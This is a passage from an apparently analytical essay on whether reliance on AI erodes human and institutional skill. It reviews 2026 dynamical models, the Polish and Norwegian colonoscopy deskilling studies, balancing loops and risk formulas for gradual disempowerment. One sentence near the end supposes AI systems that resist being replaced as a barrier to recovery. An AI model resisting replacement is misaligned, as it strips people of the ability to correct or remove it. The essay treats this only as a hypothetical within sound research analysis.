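A better test used mathematics scores from the international PISA school tests in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three adjustable numbers, the model explained about 95 percent of the variation in 102 scores. However, Park and colleagues used internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, and the scores end before chatbots became popular. The OECD average fell by 28 points over the period, including 17 points after 2018, a span that included the Covid-19 pandemic. The decline was also fairly gentle, and many kinds of loop could produce it.

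In Park and colleagues' figures, when K is 0.9, making people do 20 percent of tasks without AI raises the level at which their capability settles from 0.16 to 0.31. That is still less than a third of what they could have, although Park and colleagues suggest the rule would preserve most of it. Requiring 40 percent raises the level to 0.53.

The paper also describes dependence as practically irreversible, but its equation only partly supports this. If people stop delegating altogether, capability climbs from zero to half its maximum in about 4.6/α units of time. With the rates fitted to the school scores, this is about twice the time full delegation takes to halve capability, so relearning is slow but possible. People stay dependent in the model mainly because they keep delegating to an AI that is better than they are, and a rule about delegation could change that.

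### Where the other models get their thresholds

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, describes a stronger trap. Battu's model tracks adaptive capacity, z, which is the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems:

dz/dt = ηsz^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

People build this capacity by exploring problems for themselves, and s is how much they explore. The constants η and ρ set the speeds of growth and decay. Battu assumes that γ is greater than 1, so when little capacity is left, halving it more than halves the rate of regrowth. If γ is 2, the equation has the same shape as the inside-repair model. In Battu's example, where AI use runs from 0 to 1, capacity collapses when AI use passes about 0.58.

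Battu acknowledges that the threshold follows from the assumption about γ, and the example uses no data. Researchers could at least check the assumption by studying whether an office that loses half of its experienced caseworkers trains new ones half as fast, or much more slowly than that.

Battu also explains why the loss could stay hidden. Staff with little adaptive capacity may run a familiar routine well, but they rarely find a better one when circumstances change. In the model, the chance of finding one falls exponentially as capacity declines. With one plausible choice of settings, it becomes about 12 times smaller when capacity drops from 0.8 to 0.4. An AI system that asks users for their own diagnosis before answering might instead build capacity by making them explore more.

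Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, add the quality of the AI itself. People who lean on AI think less for themselves, so the writing from which future models learn gets worse, and eventually the models do too. In slightly simplified notation, the equations are

dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH + r₁

dQ/dt = cH − kuM + r₂

dM/dt = eQ − juM + r₃

H is human thinking, Q is data quality, M is model ability, and u is how much people rely on AI. The r terms represent outside help, such as education, and the other letters are constants.

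Wu and colleagues report a tipping point as reliance on AI rises, but their equations can't produce one while reliance is fixed, because they are linear and have a single resting state, which is stable at any reliance above zero. The reported threshold is where data quality falls most steeply as reliance rises, and reducing reliance would raise data quality again along the same curve. The equations also don't form a closed feedback loop, because neither data quality nor the AI models' ability affects human thinking. They would form one if people relied on AI more as their own skills declined. That is plausible, but Wu and colleagues offer no data on it and describe their model as conceptual.

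Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, allow AI to help as well as harm. Their model separates reasoning about new problems from accumulated knowledge, and each supports the other. Suppose AI wears down reasoning with strength n but also helps people turn reasoning into knowledge with strength p, both measured against normal human rates. Three outcomes are possible:

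- If p is less than n, both abilities decline.
- If p is between n and about 1.9 times n, knowledge rises while reasoning falls.
- If p is higher still, both improve, because the extra knowledge more than makes up for the damage to reasoning.

For example, when n is 0.5 and p is 0.7, reasoning drops by about 2 points on an IQ-like scale and knowledge rises by about 3. When p is 1.2, reasoning gains about 2 points and knowledge about 12. A tipping point appears only under harsher assumptions, such as AI at full strength more than cancelling the normal contribution of reasoning to knowledge. Jolakoski and colleagues based the human side of the model on an illustrative picture of normal ageing and varied the effects of AI without fitting them to data, so the model shows which outcomes are possible but not which to expect.

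Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, examines how people's incentives, rather than their skills, could cause lock-in. Suppose two research groups can either check what AI writes for them or pass it on unchecked. If both check, each gets a payoff of 3. If neither does, each gets 2. If only one skips the checks, it gets 4 for its speed and the other gets 1. Each group does better by skipping the checks, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both checked than if neither did. The numbers are illustrative, but they follow the order of payoffs Hila assumes, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

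Hila argues that widespread delegation could become self-reinforcing as careful users fall behind and errors spread. The argument contains no data, and the bad outcome comes from the assumed order of the payoffs. In the same argument, a penalty of 1.5 for passing on unchecked work is a possible remedy because it would make checking the better choice in every case.

### The colonoscopy evidence

Much of the worry about lost skill is based on a study of doctors who look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI for this work in late 2021. Afterwards, the appointment date determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

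The 19 doctors had been in practice for an average of nearly 28 years. Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. This fall of 6 percentage points is a relative decline of 21 percent, the figure that was widely reported. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

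Other explanations are harder to rule out, because nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI or go without it. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres filled the gap with patients from their waiting lists, performing almost twice as many of the study's examinations as before. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, though the result held after adjustment for age and sex. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good few months. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

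The doctors may also have lost concentration rather than skill. They were still using AI on other days, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such help may become less focused and motivated without it. A doctor could regain concentration much faster than skill.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and found no lasting loss or gain of skill. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before they used AI and in 27.2 percent afterwards. For less experienced doctors, the rate was 31.9 percent before AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent afterwards. Adjusted for differences between patients, their rate after AI was no better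 than their rate before it.

The Norwegian result weakens the case that doctors lose skill quickly, but doesn't settle the question. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed. The two studies also counted different things. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, an analysis of 17,604 colonoscopies, found that AI mainly helps doctors spot very small growths. If doctors lose their ability to spot these growths, a measure that ignores polyps under 5 millimetres could miss the decline.

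*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. That study and the Norwegian trial are too little evidence to estimate how quickly doctors lose skill, let alone to tell whether there is a threshold.

### From a doctor's skill to a hospital's capacity

A decline in individual skill does not necessarily reduce what an institution can do. If a hospital always uses AI, how well doctors perform with it is what affects patients, and unaided skill matters mainly when the AI fails or someone has to check it. In the Polish centres, the detection rate with AI was 25.3 percent, lower than before AI was introduced, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

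An institution's capacity also depends on how many skilled people it has and how it uses them. Suppose a benefits office has 50 caseworkers who can each settle 10 difficult claims a week by hand. If each caseworker settles 21 percent fewer claims, the office can still settle 395 a week. If it instead dismisses 40 caseworkers and the remaining 10 lose no skill, it can settle only 100. A study of individual skill would detect the first loss but miss the second, much larger one.

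Institutions can make up for less skilled staff by sending hard cases to specialists, asking for second opinions or hiring. They can also fail while everyone in them is still competent, for instance if caseworkers can see that a decision is wrong but have no authority to change it. None of the 2026 models includes these arrangements in detail, so even an accurate model of forgetting wouldn't show when an institution fails.

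### What pushes back

Society has several balancing loops that could stop a decline. The most direct is deliberate practice. American aviation regulators already recommend that airline pilots fly by hand more often when their workload is low. Offices could hold similar drills by switching off their software for a day. In simulations by Park and colleagues with K at 0.9, making AI unavailable a quarter of the time raised human capability from 0.13 to 0.35. A planned drill would give people the same practice as a real breakdown, with much less harm to the public.

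AI tools can also be designed to keep people practicing their skills. Jolakoski and colleagues describe an experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students. Those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did about 48 percent better in practice sessions than students without AI, but 17 percent worse in a later exam without it. Students who used a version with safeguards to support learning did even better in practice, and did not do significantly worse in the exam.

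Visible failures can also slow the feedback loops. If software wrongly stops thousands of payments, managers learn that they still need caseworkers. This effect weakens as AI becomes more reliable, because failures become rarer and staff have had less practice when one happens. It also occurs only if claimants can get their complaints noticed.

Competition can slow this erosion or speed it up. Patients may leave a hospital whose doctors miss too much, and companies may pay more for work that a person has checked. But if customers can't judge quality, competition rewards whoever cuts the most staff. Competition also does little for people claiming benefits, because they can't switch to another benefits office.

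Regulation and public backlash can act on many institutions at once. A government could require checks, as in Hila's game, or voters could elect a party that promised to bring caseworkers back. But delay makes recovery harder. In the inside-repair model, a backlash that begins when capacity has fallen to 0.4 has to cut the pressure from 0.20 to below 0.12 to stop the collapse, and a smaller cut would only slow it. Backlash also gets weaker if AI has eroded the newspapers and public offices it relies on.

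These brakes make endless decline less likely than a diagram showing only reinforcing loops would suggest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that researchers have to establish the direction and strength of feedback for each system. Researchers have hardly begun to do this for institutions that use AI.

### When recovery is closed off

Even a runaway decline is an existential catastrophe only if people can never recover from it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* expresses this with a formula for the probability of an existential outcome:

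P(E) = p(1 − Q) + P(E without a catastrophe)

Here p is the chance that AI contributes to a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Q is the chance that, after such a catastrophe, humanity avoids all three of extinction, the permanent loss of a viable civilisation and the permanent loss of meaningful influence. A society that rebuilt its power stations under a permanent dictatorship therefore wouldn't count as recovered. The last term covers outcomes that arrive without a catastrophe, including gradual disempowerment.

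Suppose p is 10 percent, Q is 95 percent and the last term is 1 percent. The total risk is then 0.5 percent plus 1 percent, or 1.5 percent. If erosion weakened the institutions that would lead the recovery and Q fell to 80 percent, the total would double to 3 percent, although a catastrophe would be no more likely. Erosion can therefore raise the total risk substantially even if it never causes a catastrophe itself.

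Q can also be misleading on its own. Suppose new laws cut p from 10 to 2 percent, mostly by preventing disasters from which people would have recovered, and the chance of a permanent loss through catastrophe falls from 0.5 to 0.4 percent. Q drops from 95 to 80 percent even though the world is safer, because the remaining disasters are the hardest to recover from.

The formula has no separate recovery term for slow erosion, but the same reasoning applies. The chance of permanent disempowerment is the chance that people lose their influence multiplied by the chance that they can never regain it. That second probability would be close to zero once the pressure ended if repair came from outside, but it could be high if repair had to come entirely from inside.

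Evidence that a loss is permanent will always be hard to get. A country that hadn't restored its civil service 20 years after automating it might still do so later. To call the loss irreversible, researchers would have to explain what had blocked each route to recovery, such as the death of the last people who knew the work, or AI systems that resisted replacement. A country could also recover without bringing back the old offices, as long as people could again understand and change what the government did.

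### Telling the loops apart

Slower recovery from small shocks may be a warning sign. After a minor setback, such as several caseworkers falling ill, researchers could measure how long the office takes to regain half of the lost capacity. As d rises from 0.07 to 0.15, this time falls from 0.65 to 0.60 units in the outside-repair model. In the inside-repair model, it rises from 1.3 to 5.0 units, even though the office still has 70 percent of its capacity. Jolakoski and colleagues find the same slowing near the tipping point in their model.

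This sign could give a false alarm, because recovery might slow for ordinary reasons, such as a hiring freeze. A sudden jump in pressure could also push an office past its threshold before anyone saw a trend. Jolakoski and colleagues caution that their model would have to include random shocks and differences between people before anyone could use slowing recovery for monitoring.

Experiments would provide stronger evidence. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised trials in which doctors work both with and without AI, which would separate the effect of AI from changes in patients and workload. To test for lasting effects, Battu proposes bringing teams to the same level of AI use by different routes. For example, one team might increase its use slowly while another used AI very heavily and then cut back. If the heavy users then did worse on unfamiliar problems and stayed worse, that would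 be evidence of a trap, whereas equal performance would mean that the teams' history didn't matter and a trap was unlikely.

A retraining trial could go further by randomly assigning offices that had lost a lot of skill to two groups. Both groups would reduce their use of AI by the same amount, but one would also receive experienced trainers. If both recovered, reducing AI use would be enough. If only the group with trainers recovered, the inside-repair model would fit better, and governments would have a strong reason to keep some experts in practice before they needed them.

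Even this trial could overstate how well a whole country would recover. Offices in the trial could hire retired caseworkers or learn from neighbouring offices that had never automated, and their quick recovery might depend on that help. Researchers could ban such help during the trial, but they would also need to count the people in the country who could still do the work and estimate how soon they would retire.
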